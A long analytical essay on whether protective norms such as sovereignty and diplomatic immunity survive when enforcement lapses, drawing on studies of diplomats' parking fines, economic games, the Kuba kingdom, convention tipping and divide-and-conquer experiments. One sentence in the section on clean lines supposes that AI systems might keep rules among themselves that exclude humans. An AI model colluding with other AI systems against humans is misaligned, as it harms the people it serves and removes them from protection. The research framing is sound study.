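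Hurd tries to rule out coercion and self-interest as explanations for why states respect each other's sovereignty. Many borders are undefended, and some, such as Canada's with the United States, are indefensible. If only force kept states apart, weak ones should disappear often, yet by his count conquest had eliminated just one state since 1945, South Vietnam. That is a good argument against coercion as a general explanation. His argument against self-interest is weaker. He acknowledges that self-interested states might respect borders because conquest is no longer profitable, voters would object, or their trade or reputation would suffer. He replies that such states would constantly recalculate whether to respect borders, which foreign ministries hardly ever do.

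Wendt makes the same argument about the Bahamas, which the United States could easily conquer. He thinks American policymakers have never considered whether conquest would be worthwhile, and concludes that they have internalized sovereignty so deeply that the idea does not occur to them. But he also concedes that it probably wouldn't be worthwhile, since the United States gets most of what it could want from the Bahamas through trade. People do not keep recalculating when the answer is obvious. A shopper who never thinks of stealing a newspaper may be honest, or may have decided long ago that a newspaper isn't worth the trouble. The case therefore fails the condition that the strong party must be tempted. The idea of taking territory by force also hasn't disappeared from American politics. In January 2025, two weeks before he returned to the presidency, Donald Trump declined to rule out military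 force to acquire Greenland or the Panama Canal.

Wendt's better evidence is a comparison by the sociologist David Strang. Since 1415, polities that European states recognized as sovereign have survived at much higher rates than those they did not recognize. Recognized states may have been better armed or had stronger allies, which would explain part of the difference. Wendt answers that Singapore and Monaco flourish even though they are far weaker, relative to their potential conquerors, than the Aztecs or Incas were. If the comparison holds, recognition protects weak states, but only those the norm covers.

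### Signs of the reason behind compliance

Breaches, and chances to commit one unnoticed, are better evidence of why a state complies than routine compliance is. Suppose a fire empties Middle's embassy, and North's firefighters find the safe open with nobody watching. If North complied only from fear of South, they would have orders to photograph the papers. They would probably have the same orders if North complied only to protect its own diplomats, since Middle can't retaliate for something it doesn't know about. If North's crews repeatedly close the safe and leave, the most likely reason is belief or an ingrained role. But some self-interested compliance needs no witness. A driver alone on a mountain road keeps to the correct side in case another car comes round the bend. This kind of evidence is also hard to get, because outsiders seldom learn what a government did in secret until there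 is a leak or its archives are opened.

Concealment is easier to detect, although its meaning is less clear. If North burgles the embassy and makes it look like an ordinary theft, it must expect somebody to object. That is good evidence that the norm still has force among other states or North's own citizens, but poor evidence of whether the burglars are afraid of a penalty or ashamed of themselves. An open raid is a worse sign for the norm, since it suggests that North either no longer fears the objectors or rejects the rule.

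Governments also justify their breaches. North, for example, might claim that the ambassador had forfeited her immunity by spying. Wendt thinks actors start to offer such justifications when they accept a norm out of self-interest, so a public excuse doesn't show that a government believes in the norm. Private discussion is better evidence. If ministers expect no outsider to read their minutes and still worry about whether a raid would be lawful, their concern is probably not for show, although they may fear prosecution.

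Guilt is closely tied to belief, but an apology is easy to fake. It is more convincing when whoever makes it gives up something valuable and the recipient could not have forced it. If North dismissed its intelligence chief and compensated Middle after South had lost interest, fear would be a poor explanation, though North might still be acting out of concern for its reputation with other states.

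The 1984 siege of the Libyan embassy in London shows how hard it is to separate respect for diplomatic immunity from self-interest. In April of that year, someone inside the embassy fired on demonstrators and killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. Britain had strong reasons to storm the building and the means to do it, but it surrounded the embassy for eleven days, broke off relations and let the occupants go home. This looks like respect for immunity, even though it meant letting the shooter leave. But Libyan forces had surrounded the British embassy in Tripoli, and a raid in London would have put the diplomats there in danger. A clearer test would need a host country that had no diplomats or citizens within the other state's reach and no worry that third countries would copy its example.

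### Disputes over internalized norms

Finnemore and Sikkink describe compliance with an internalized norm as almost automatic, and the norm as no longer controversial. García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, disputes both claims, building on Antje Wiener's view that norms are always open to contestation. For García Iommi, a norm is internalized when it has three things among the people it concerns: formal validity (roughly, it is official), social recognition (the group acknowledges it) and cultural validation (it makes sense to individuals in light of their own background). People may still break such a norm, and they continue to argue about how it applies. She adds a fourth stage to the norm life cycle, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or is replaced by another. Her test case is the prohibition of torture.

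The torture case supports her argument that internalizing a norm does not end debate about it. The United States ratified the UN convention against torture in 1994. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could use methods most people would have thought the convention prohibited. They also argued that necessity or self-defence could justify methods that broke the American law against torture, and that this law could not constitutionally bind the president's conduct of a war. The convention and the law stayed in force, but they gave prisoners much less protection.

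The narrow definition is less of a problem for Hurd, because someone can believe they ought to obey a rule and still disagree with others about what it requires. Hurd also observes that convictions can lead people to break laws as well as keep them. The claim that a president at war could set the prohibition aside is harder to reconcile with such a belief. But the dispute over the definition is still a reason to qualify the prediction that a believer will keep complying. North's officials might sincerely respect diplomatic immunity and still persuade themselves that Middle's ambassador is not really a diplomat.

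The case also exposes a simplification that Hurd acknowledges, which is treating a state as a single actor that can feel obliged to follow a rule. Alberto Mora, the general counsel of the US Navy, fought the new interrogation methods from inside the government while other officials defended them. It makes little sense to ask whether "the United States" had internalized the prohibition, because some officials had and others had not, or had done so less deeply. What happened to the prisoners depended on which officials held which posts.

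Niemann and Schillinger (2016), in *Contestation 'all the way down'?*, argue that Wiener's approach starts from the premise that the meanings of norms are unstable but ends by treating norms as facts. A dispute over a norm does not always mean that the norm is weakening. Stimmer's (2019) typology covers both disputes that never end and disputes that lead to agreement.

García Iommi's definition allows a norm to be internalized even while people regularly break it, so internalization no longer predicts restraint, or whether the norm will protect the weak. The older definition equates internalization with automatic compliance, so any later breach can be taken to show that the violator had never really internalized the norm. This makes the theory as hard to refute as that of a realist who infers a hidden interest from every act of restraint. Researchers can avoid both problems by looking for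 evidence of belief before the enforcer leaves or the gains vanish, in private papers, professional training or surveys, and then checking whether believers behave differently from everyone else.

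## What remains when enforcement stops

To separate conviction from fear and self-interest, researchers have found or created settings where the penalty or reward was missing and measured what people did.

### Diplomats who could ignore their parking fines

Diplomatic immunity frees diplomats from penalties that apply to everyone else. Until late 2002, New York City could ticket a diplomat's car but could do nothing if the driver ignored the fine. In about five years, diplomats at the United Nations ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) uses the city's records to compare the missions of 149 countries, which together had about 1,700 diplomats.

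Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid parking tickets each per year and Egypt's 141, while those from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had practically none. Fisman and Miguel compared these figures with an index of how corrupt experts and investors judged each country to be. Among missions of the same size, a drop in corruption from Nigeria's level to Norway's was associated with about 80 percent fewer unpaid tickets. The pattern held after they adjusted for national income, and it also held for tickets issued at night and well away from the UN. But the index leaves much unexplained, since Kuwait had the worst record despite scoring as fairly clean, and Colombia had no unpaid tickets despite scoring as fairly corrupt.

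Something these drivers brought from home seems to have restrained them, but the restraint weakened. Unpaid tickets rose the longer a diplomat stayed in New York, perhaps because drivers learned that nothing would happen to them. The proportional rise was steepest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who started from a very low level. This last finding is less certain than the others because it lost statistical significance when Fisman and Miguel allowed for fixed differences between individual diplomats.

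In October 2002 the State Department let New York City strip the diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid parking tickets, and violations fell by about 98 percent. A credible penalty therefore changed behaviour more than the difference between Nigerian and Norwegian norms did.

The main doubt is whether enforcement was absent before 2002. A Norwegian who paid for parking may have been afraid of his own foreign ministry or of the newspapers at home. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about the unpaid tickets, most of them about the problem in general. Diplomats who offended early in their posting did not leave any sooner, and a former city commissioner told the researchers that missions hardly ever punished their staff over tickets. Fisman and Miguel concede that this evidence is not conclusive. They also found that countries receiving American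 economic aid had roughly half as many unpaid tickets as otherwise similar countries. They suggest goodwill as the reason, but self-interest may also explain it, since a government that depends on American money has reason not to annoy its hosts.

### Habits from a game that rewarded cooperation

The diplomats' habits had formed over years in societies that differ in many ways. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) instead tried to create habits in less than twenty minutes, and randomly assigned people to the conditions meant to form them.

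Ninety-six people in a Harvard laboratory played the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the cooperative condition, each pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing again after each round, so on average seven more rounds would follow. A player who defected on a cooperating partner gained 1 unit at once but could lose 3 units in every later round if the partner retaliated. In the other condition, defecting gained 2 units and the chance of another round was only 1 in 8, so the expected loss from retaliation was about 0.4 units. Players mostly cooperated in the first condition and mostly defected in the second.

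Everyone then played one-off games in which nobody could retaliate later. In the dictator game, one player decides how many of 100 units to give to another, who has no say. Players from the cooperative condition gave away 22.7 percent on average, and the others 9.5 percent. The researchers had set the starting sums so that the cooperators finished no richer, so earnings don't explain the difference. In an online version with 237 Americans, the recipients had not taken part in the earlier rounds, so the dictators had no favours to return. They gave 27.4 percent after the cooperative condition and 16.5 percent after the other. In a further experiment with 122 people, players from the cooperative condition also spent more of their own money on punishing selfish strangers who had done them no harm.

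Behaviour that had been rewarded in one setting carried over to another where it no longer was. But the experiments had no group that skipped the first stage, so it is unclear whether cooperating made people more generous or defecting made them more selfish. Good conduct outlasted the incentive for it only if cooperating made people more generous. Peysakhovich and Rand also did not test how long the effect lasts. They cite two earlier experiments in which players moved from a repeated game that rewarded cooperation to one that did not. After the move, cooperation started somewhat above its eventual level and then fell quickly.

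The effect also depended on how people made decisions. After the games, the players answered three short problems, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Among the 31 who got all three right, the earlier condition had no statistically significant effect on generosity. Peysakhovich and Rand infer that people carry over a rule of thumb, which they can override if they stop to think. This is discouraging for a weak party that depends on a government's habits, because a ministry that spends months weighing an annexation resembles the careful players more than the intuitive ones.

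### Courts on either side of a vanished border

A laboratory session cannot show what happens over generations. The Habsburg Empire governed much of central and eastern Europe until it collapsed in 1918, and its old border runs through several present-day countries, including Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Within each country, people on both sides of the border have since lived under the same national institutions. In *The empire is dead, long live the empire!*, Becker, Boeckh and colleagues compared people living within a limited distance of the old border. Soil, distance from markets and similar conditions should change only gradually across that area, so a sudden difference at the border probably results from the border's history.

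A study found that people on the Habsburg side of the empire's former border trust the courts and the police more, and that both are less corrupt there. As a check, the study repeated the analysis with imaginary borders, and the results supported a real Habsburg effect. An empire's influence on how citizens and officials deal with each other can apparently outlast the empire by about a century.

The study does not show whether judges on the Habsburg side would refuse a bribe that nobody could discover. The states that replaced the empire have their own police and penalties for bribery. Citizens who expect an honest court may also be quicker to report a judge who asks for money, and a judge who expects to be reported may stay honest for that reason. In that case, the Habsburg side has kept a better system of enforcement.

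### Why strong enforcement may leave less behind

*The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (Lowes, Nunn and colleagues, 2017) found that descendants of people who lived in the Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, were less scrupulous about following rules than their neighbours. This suggests that good institutions don't reliably teach people to follow rules. From the early seventeenth century the kingdom had courts with juries and appeals, a police force and taxes. The Lele, who lived across the Kasai river, traced their descent to the same mythical ancestor as the central Kuba but never had a centralized state. The rivers largely determined who ended up inside the kingdom, so the comparison is something like a natural experiment.

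In 2013 and 2014 the researchers recruited 499 people, 80 of them Kuba, in the city of Kananga, about 300 kilometres by road from the Kuba capital. Each participant went alone into a tent with thirty 100-franc notes, worth two or three days' wages, and a die with three black and three white sides. Before each roll, the participant privately decided which colour stood for themselves and which for another party, such as a fellow citizen or the provincial government. The roll determined whose envelope the note should go into. Nobody could catch an individual cheating, but honest players would give away 1,500 francs on average. The actual average was 1,002, and Kuba participants gave 112 francs less than the rest. In a narrower comparison of 105 people, the central Kuba gave 141 francs less than the Lele.

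In another game, participants divided real banknotes in the tent and could pocket some of them. Eight of the 80 Kuba participants (10 percent) did so at least once, compared with 3.8 percent of the others. Because so few people stole, this result is less certain than the one with the die.

Lowes and colleagues explain the pattern with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, in which parents decide how much effort to put into teaching their children to dislike cheating. The parents care about what the child does, not why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teaching honesty takes effort worth 3 to a parent, that a child who cheats would cause the parent distress worth 10, and that a child who has learned honesty never cheats. Without police, an untaught child cheats half the time, so teaching saves the parent 5, which is more than the effort it takes. If good policing reduces the untaught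 child's cheating to one time in ten, teaching saves only 1, so the parent doesn't teach. The children behave well until the police leave, and then they cheat more than children whose parents never had police.

The parents' answers fit this account. The researchers picked four qualities related to rule-following, such as obedience and responsibility, from a list of qualities that children might learn at home. Central Kuba respondents were about 16 percentage points less likely than the Lele to call these important, against an average of 63 percent. The two groups did not differ significantly on qualities such as imagination.

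A long record of compliance with a protective norm under a strong enforcer might therefore be a bad sign. If South's threats have reliably kept North out of Middle's embassy for fifty years, North's intelligence service has had little reason to teach its recruits that embassies are off limits. Once South loses interest, North's officers may be less restrained than those of a country that never had a rival to fear.

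The Kuba kingdom is only one case, and Lowes and colleagues warn that they cannot separate the influence of its courts from that of its taxes or its prosperity. Other studies have found that countries with better institutions tend to have more cooperative citizens. Lowes and colleagues suspect that causation in those cases partly runs the other way, because people who already follow rules are more likely to build good institutions. In Tabellini's model, enforcement can also strengthen conviction, since parents teach honesty more when enforcement targets dealings between socially distant parties. A Cato Institute research brief on the Kuba study describes when laws displace inner motives as an open question.

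The Kuba and Habsburg findings can both be right because they concern different things. People may trust their courts because the courts work, and for the same reason put less effort into teaching their children to behave when no one is enforcing the rules. The contrast with Peysakhovich and Rand's laboratory experiment is harder to explain. Their players took a direct part in enforcement, since each could retaliate against a partner who defected, whereas Kuba subjects could leave much of it to judges and police. Perhaps people absorb a norm better when they help to enforce it, but neither study tested that.

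### Stable and unstable surroundings

*Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), by the economists Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, examines why some societies keep their customs much longer than others. Nunn also co-wrote the Kuba study. They start from the idea that when a village's climate stays much the same from one generation to the next, the customs that suited the grandparents will probably suit the grandchildren, who can copy them instead of working everything out afresh. Inherited customs are a poor guide if the climate keeps changing.

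One study used reconstructions of past climate from the year 500 to 1900 to measure how much the climate varied between generations where different populations' ancestors lived. People whose ancestors had more variable climates said in surveys that tradition mattered less to them. Their societies also held on less firmly to customs, including those about women's work and polygamy. Among the children of immigrants to the United States, those from populations with unstable climates were less likely to marry within their own group or to speak its language at home. These are correlations, and a variable climate might have affected culture in other ways, such as through migration.

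The finding suggests that people will have reason to rely less on tradition in a period of fast change. That is bad for any protective norm that rests mainly on custom, even one that nobody objects to, because people who see one inherited rule after another stop working may lose respect for the rest. But Giuliano and Nunn studied instability that recurred over many generations, so we can infer little from their work about how fast attachment to tradition fades when change is sudden. By their reasoning, people with a long history of stability should enter such a period strongly attached to their customs, and may keep to them for a while after the original reasons have gone. This could give a weak party more time, though the study does not estimate how much.

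### From individuals to governments and stronger parties

All of this evidence concerns individuals, and a government can behave differently from the people in it. It can replace an official who has scruples, it usually has time to calculate, and its officials may keep to their roles whatever they would do on their own. The diplomats come closest to a test of state conduct because they were government employees, but they parked where they did for their own convenience. Their record is some evidence of the norms in their home societies, but much weaker evidence of whether their governments would keep a promise to a weaker neighbour when doing so was against their interests.

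The sums at stake were mostly small too. A dictator in the laboratory had 100 units to divide, worth $3.33, so the players from the cooperative condition gave up about 44 cents more than the others. The stakes in Kananga were far higher for the participants, most of whom were poor, and people of every background there kept well over half of the money on average. If restraint becomes rarer as the temptation grows, as Downs and his colleagues' model of treaties suggests, these experiments overstate how much restraint would survive when a state could seize a province.

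The dictator game comes closest to giving one party complete power over another, because the recipient can neither refuse nor retaliate. But the dictators held that power for only one decision. They chose before learning which role they would have, and afterwards they returned to lives in which they needed other people. The diplomats' freedom from parking enforcement was also temporary, ending when they went home or when New York took away their license plates. None of these studies followed someone who had become far stronger than the people around them, no longer needed those people, and expected that to continue.

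## Norms as equilibria and how they tip

The diplomats and dictator-game players decided alone, but powerful states and officials usually watch what others like them do. Each may follow a norm mainly because it expects the others to. Such a norm can hold without deep conviction or a central enforcer. It can also collapse suddenly, or stop protecting one group while still protecting everyone else.

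### Conventions and expectations

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York City if they could not communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Terminal, and nearly all chose noon. The booth was a focal point, a solution that stands out to everyone involved. Schelling applied the same idea to limits in war. Two enemies can settle on "no gas" without talks because "some gas" would leave open how much, where and against whom.

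David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) built on Schelling's work. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people redialled, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call stayed disconnected. Once people expected the original caller to redial, each did best by following that rule, though the opposite rule would have worked equally well. The rule was a self-enforcing equilibrium because conforming was each person's best choice as long as enough others conformed.

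*The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), by the economist Peyton Young, models how conventions can change without anyone planning it. People in the model look at a sample of what others have recently done, choose the best response to it, and occasionally make mistakes. A population usually stays with one convention for a long time, until a run of mistakes tips it into another.

Protective norms, unlike the telephone rule, require the strong to give something up. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people prefer to follow such norms on condition that they expect most others to follow them and believe most others think they should. A norm can therefore disappear when expectations change, even if nobody's values do. In a 2009 experiment, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told players in a dictator game what earlier players had done and what they had thought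 right. When the two conflicted, the players mostly did what others had done. This suggests that an open breach by a leading state may damage a norm in a way that declarations of support cannot repair.

### A threshold model

Suppose a group of strong states has a norm against taking territory from small neighbours, and a share *x* of them conforms. A conformer gets 10*x* + *b* and a defector gets 10(1 − *x*). The terms with 10 stand for the advantage of acting as others do, such as keeping their trust and avoiding their retaliation. The norm's own benefit, *b*, might be the value of having a small state as a buffer, and it does not depend on how many conform.

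Conforming is better than defecting when 10*x* + *b* > 10(1 − *x*), or *x* > (10 − *b*)/20. If everyone conforms at the start, the norm falls once committed dissenters, who defect whatever others do, push *x* below that threshold.

| Norm's own benefit (*b*) | Conforming pays if *x* is above | Dissenters needed to overturn a universal norm | Each state's payoff if all conform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | just over 70% | 14 |
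| 0 | 0.5 | just over 50% | 10 |
| −4 | 0.7 | just over 30% | 6 |
| −10 | 1 | any at all | 0 |

If every state defected, each would get 10. At *b* = −4 a conformer gets only 6, so all the states would be better off without the norm, but none defects because a lone defector gets roughly 0. The fall in *b* from 4 to −4 changes nobody's behaviour and only reduces how much dissent the norm can survive.

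If 31 percent of the states defect at *b* = −4, conformers get 2.9 and defectors 3.1, so the next state has a slight reason to leave. That reason grows with each departure, and once half have left, conformers get 1 and defectors 5. At *b* = −9 a universal norm would still hold, but defection by slightly more than 5 percent of states would end it. An observer who measured only compliance could not detect this weakness beforehand, because every state would be complying.

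Restoring a norm's benefit is not enough to revive the norm once it has collapsed. If *b* returned to 4 after every state had defected, a state that conformed alone would get about 4, while each of the others would get 10. About 30 percent of the states would have to return to the norm together. States that conform out of conviction, whatever the others do, can stop a collapse, but at *b* = −4 they would have to make up more than 70 percent of the group to keep the others conforming.

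The norm's survival at *b* = −4 counts as persistence if defectors lose because other states think annexation is wrong and punish it, but not if they lose only because they act differently from everyone else, like a driver on the wrong side of the road.

The model also treats all states as equal. A dominant state may have less to gain from acting as others do. If it gains 3 instead of 10, then at *b* = −4 it gets −1 by conforming with everyone else and 0 by defecting alone. It would leave at once, and smaller states would probably give its departure more attention than an ordinary member's.

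### A quarter of the group

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues put committed dissenters into groups of real people. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not. Players saw only the names from their own pair and did not know how large the group was.

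Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates working for the researchers then began typing a different name and never gave in. In the five groups where confederates made up 21 percent or less of the players, an average of only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, at least 72 percent of the other players adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether the new name spread.

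In the worked model, the threshold is 50 percent when neither option has an advantage (*b* = 0). This is higher than in the experiment because states in the model know how many others conform, whereas the players knew only their own recent encounters. Centola and colleagues predicted about 80 percent of players' choices by assuming that each used the name they had encountered most often in roughly the last twelve rounds. If a quarter of the group insists on a new name, the chance that it makes up a majority of twelve random encounters is about 1 in 70. If a fifth insists, the chance is about 1 in 250. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for the rest, and the confederates never switch back. Longer memories make a convention harder to overturn. In simulations with a memory of 100 encounters, the threshold rose to about 40 percent.

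Dissenters may also be more likely to overturn a norm the longer they persist. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed minorities that move around a network, and found that in many settings they eventually converted everyone. In those settings, the size of the minority affected how long this took. They also cite a similar earlier result for conventions among language-model agents.

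Centola and colleagues do not claim that 25 percent is a universal threshold. In their simulations, a minority of less than 10 percent could overturn the old convention when the new one was worth twice as much. The more serious limitation is that typing one name is as easy as typing another. Nobody was tempted to abandon the old name for gain, nobody thought it morally right, and no outsider depended on it. The confederates were also following instructions, so losing money gave them no reason to stop, whereas a government that breaks a norm first has to bear the consequences itself.

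### When the payoffs turn against the norm

A group's interests can also change while its norm stays in place. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, created this situation with 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, in 54 groups, most with 20 members. Each period, players met in random pairs and chose blue or green. Blue paid everyone more at first, and it became the norm. Then, period by period, more players earned more from green, until practically all of them did. Everyone knew how this worked. Players who failed to match paid a penalty that grew with the share of the group choosing the other colour, so the first to leave blue lost the most.

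Andreoni and colleagues calculated what share of players had to leave the norm before the rest were better off leaving too. Their formula is 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*, where *p* is the maximum penalty and *b* is the gain from leaving the norm. In the worked model, *b* has the reverse meaning. When the gain is 40 percent of the maximum penalty, the threshold is 30 percent, the same as in the row for *b* = −4.

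None of the six groups with a threshold of 43 percent abandoned blue, although nearly everyone would eventually have earned more from green. All six groups changed when the threshold was 30 percent, and five of six did when it was 23 percent. In another condition, players set the penalties themselves, so high that the threshold averaged 40 percent, and only one of six groups changed. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler explain in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that players who still preferred blue chose high penalties first, and some who preferred green then did the same to avoid the losses of a disorderly transition. The researchers' model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of these 24 groups.

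A norm can therefore survive after nearly everyone who follows it would prefer another. The researchers regard this as a trap, and it was one for their players, but the same inertia helps a weak party that relies on a protective norm. That protection is not secure, though. In two further conditions, the researchers kept the threshold at 43 percent and changed only what players learned about each other's preferences. Five of six groups abandoned blue after a poll in which players could state their preferred colour, and four of six did so when the instructions described which preferences had prevailed in other groups. By analogy, a summit at which strong parties admitted that a norm no longer suited them might end the norm without any change in their interests.

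Faster information about behaviour had much less effect, and only one of six groups changed. The information may have discouraged potential leaders by showing them how few others had moved. Most players who led change earned less than they would have if everyone had kept choosing blue. They tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity, and those traits may be more or less common among governments than among students in San Diego.

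### Hidden preferences

People often conceal that they want a norm to end. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification and examines it in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He had earlier used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. In a poll of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76 percent said the peaceful revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

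In Kuran's explanation, people have different thresholds for joining a protest. Suppose ten people privately oppose a government. The first will protest alone, the second and third will join once 20 percent are protesting, the fourth at 30 percent, and so on up to the ninth at 80 percent and the tenth at 100 percent. One person protests and nobody follows. But if the second person becomes slightly bolder and joins at 10 percent, the two protesters bring in the third, then the fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting. An outsider could hardly have told the two situations apart beforehand.

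The same could happen to a norm among the strong, if each government privately wants to be rid of it but praises it in public because the others seem to believe in it. The norm would seem secure until one government spoke frankly. Preference falsification can also delay a norm's recovery, since officials who still think a minority deserves protection may keep quiet once their colleagues appear to have turned against it. In the San Diego experiment, most groups stayed with blue at the high threshold even though everyone knew preferences were moving toward green. If governments don't know what the others want, such a norm should last even longer, and its end should be harder to predict.

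### Abuse with another group's consent

In these models a norm either holds for everyone or collapses. But the strong might keep a norm among themselves and stop applying it to one group. That could be worse for the group than a general collapse, because the strong would be united against it.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler faces two groups, A and B, and has to back down only if both resist, so he can abuse A and keep B's consent by giving it a share of the gains. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, use a version in which the abuse takes 6 from A. Half of this is lost, and the ruler receives the other 3 and passes 1 to B. If the parties meet only once and B cares only about its own payoff, B will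 not resist, even if it feels no hostility toward A, because it would lose its share and use up some of its own resources. A knows this and gives in too.

Weingast's solution depends on the parties meeting repeatedly. A and B each resist every abuse, whoever the victim is, as long as the other has always done the same. If either ever stands by, cooperation ends and the ruler abuses both from then on. If resisting lowers each group's payoff by 1, B gives up 2 today by helping A (the share of 1 and the 1 lost by resisting) but avoids losing 6 in every later period. Helping is worthwhile if B values the next period at more than a quarter of the present one.

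But permanent abuse of A with B's consent is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Patience makes joint resistance possible but doesn't guarantee it. The outcome depends on what A and B expect of each other. An agreed list of limits can help because it gives both groups the same breaches to look for.

Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II drove the Whigs from local power with Tory support. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories too, and in 1688 leaders from both parties invited William of Orange to intervene. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 stated what a king could not do, such as suspend laws or raise taxes without Parliament. The settlement protected Whigs and Tories from the Crown, but it left out Catholics, who could not sit in Parliament until 1829. Limits on power thus held among Protestants for more than a century while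 the law discriminated against Catholics.

Cason and Mui tested the game in laboratories in the United States and Australia. After the first ten periods, more than 95 percent of the leaders' abuses targeted only one of the two subordinates. When players met new partners each period and could not communicate, leaders committed such abuses about 92 percent of the time in the later periods. The rate was about 67 percent when the same three people stayed together throughout, and below 45 percent when the subordinates could also exchange private messages about whether they intended to resist.

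The decisive message came from the player who stood to benefit from the abuse. The two players successfully resisted together in 48 to 70 percent of cases when both signalled resistance, but in at most 4 percent when that player did not. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) found that successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent when players could write freely instead of sending restricted messages. When Cason and Mui replaced individual players with groups in another experiment, they found the same rates of resistance and abuse, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the results apply to organizations.

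### Clean lines and the fear of being next

B's decision depends on how much abandoning A raises B's own risk of becoming the next victim. Suppose again that B would lose 2 in total by resisting, and that the next victim would lose 6 in each of ten periods, or 60 altogether. If consent raises B's risk by 1 percentage point, the expected loss is 0.6, and B does better to consent. At 10 points the expected loss is 6, and B does better to resist, provided A also resists. The two options are equal when the increase is a little over 3 points.

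A rule aimed at one group is less likely to harm its own supporters, and so turn them against it, when it clearly separates the two groups. At the end of the nineteenth century, white politicians in the American South used literacy and property tests to stop black citizens from voting. Poor whites had reason to oppose these tests because they could fail them too. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 therefore exempted men who had been entitled to vote at the start of 1867, or whose fathers or grandfathers had been. Almost no black men qualified for the exemption. The number of black voters on the state's rolls fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. White registration also fell, though much less, so the exemption did not protect poor whites as fully as its supporters had promised.

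When a line like this is widely understood, breaking the norm outside it need not weaken the norm inside it. In the threshold model, *x* falls if other states see an attack on Middle as a breach, because they then expect less conformity, but it stays the same if they agree that the norm never covered Middle. The United States could break treaties with Native nations without leading European governments to doubt its treaties with them. AI systems might likewise keep rules among themselves that exclude humans.

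Clear lines can also help the weak, if they define a forbidden act instead of a protected group. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, study officials whom a ruler asks to violate people's rights. If everyone knows what human rights law forbids, and knows that the others know it, each official can better predict whether colleagues will refuse. When a rule forbids imprisoning anyone without trial, the first exception is visibly a breach. If the rule protects only citizens, the government can detain foreigners without breaking it, and citizens have little reason to worry when it does.

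Fear of being next can also keep B from resisting, because the ruler may punish B for helping A. In one set of eight-period games run by Cason and Mui, only the beneficiary resisted the first abuse in nine cases, and in eight of them the leader made that player the next victim. When the researchers shuffled the players' labels so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, resistance by beneficiaries rose from about 13 to 30 percent. Governments that defend a weak state can seldom do so anonymously.

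The powerful have good reasons to maintain protections for one another. In Myerson's (2008) *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, a leader whom nobody can hold to account attracts little support, because potential supporters expect him to cheat them after he wins. He does better by giving them a council that can depose him if he breaks his promises. The council protects the supporters he needs but has no similar reason to defend anyone else.

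Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model of coalitions among armed people helps show when the fear of being next protects a potential victim. Suppose three people have 3, 4 and 5 guns, and the side with more guns wins a fight. Any two could expel the third, but the better-armed of the two could then expel the other. The weaker member of each pair therefore has reason to refuse, and all three stay. If they each had 4 guns, two could expel the third safely, because neither could then defeat the other.

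If a fourth person has no guns, expelling him leaves the balance among the other three unchanged, so none of them has to worry that it makes them more vulnerable. If he had even one gun, he could join the people with 3 and 4 guns to expel the one with 5, and afterwards the person with 3 would need him to match the one with 4. That would make him fairly safe, but only for as long as his gun affected the balance.

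## Contestation, erosion and the death of norms

In the threshold model, every state went on complying while the norm lost much of its ability to survive dissent. Researchers therefore need evidence beyond conduct to tell whether a real norm is weakening. They use "robustness" to mean a norm's capacity to stay accepted and keep affecting behaviour when challenged.

### Measuring robustness

Suppose North has burgled Middle's embassy and other governments have found out. They could judge how strong diplomatic immunity remains by what governments say about it in general, how many embassies are left alone, how others react to the burglary, and whether the Vienna Convention is still in force and courts still apply it. These measures can give different results. Burglaries could multiply while the convention stays in force, or more governments could call immunity outdated even though burglaries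 are still rare.

*Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (Lesch and Zimmermann 2025) reviews measures of norm strength. These include a norm's legal character, compliance with it and "concordance", roughly how far states endorse it in what they say. Researchers often combine these measures, but the measures rest on different concepts and have often led to competing conclusions.

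*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) defines a norm as stable as long as compliance is fairly high and states still describe breaches as breaches. A norm is eroding when breaches become widespread and nobody calls them breaches any more. The paper sets no figure for compliance because the achievable level differs from norm to norm.

### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

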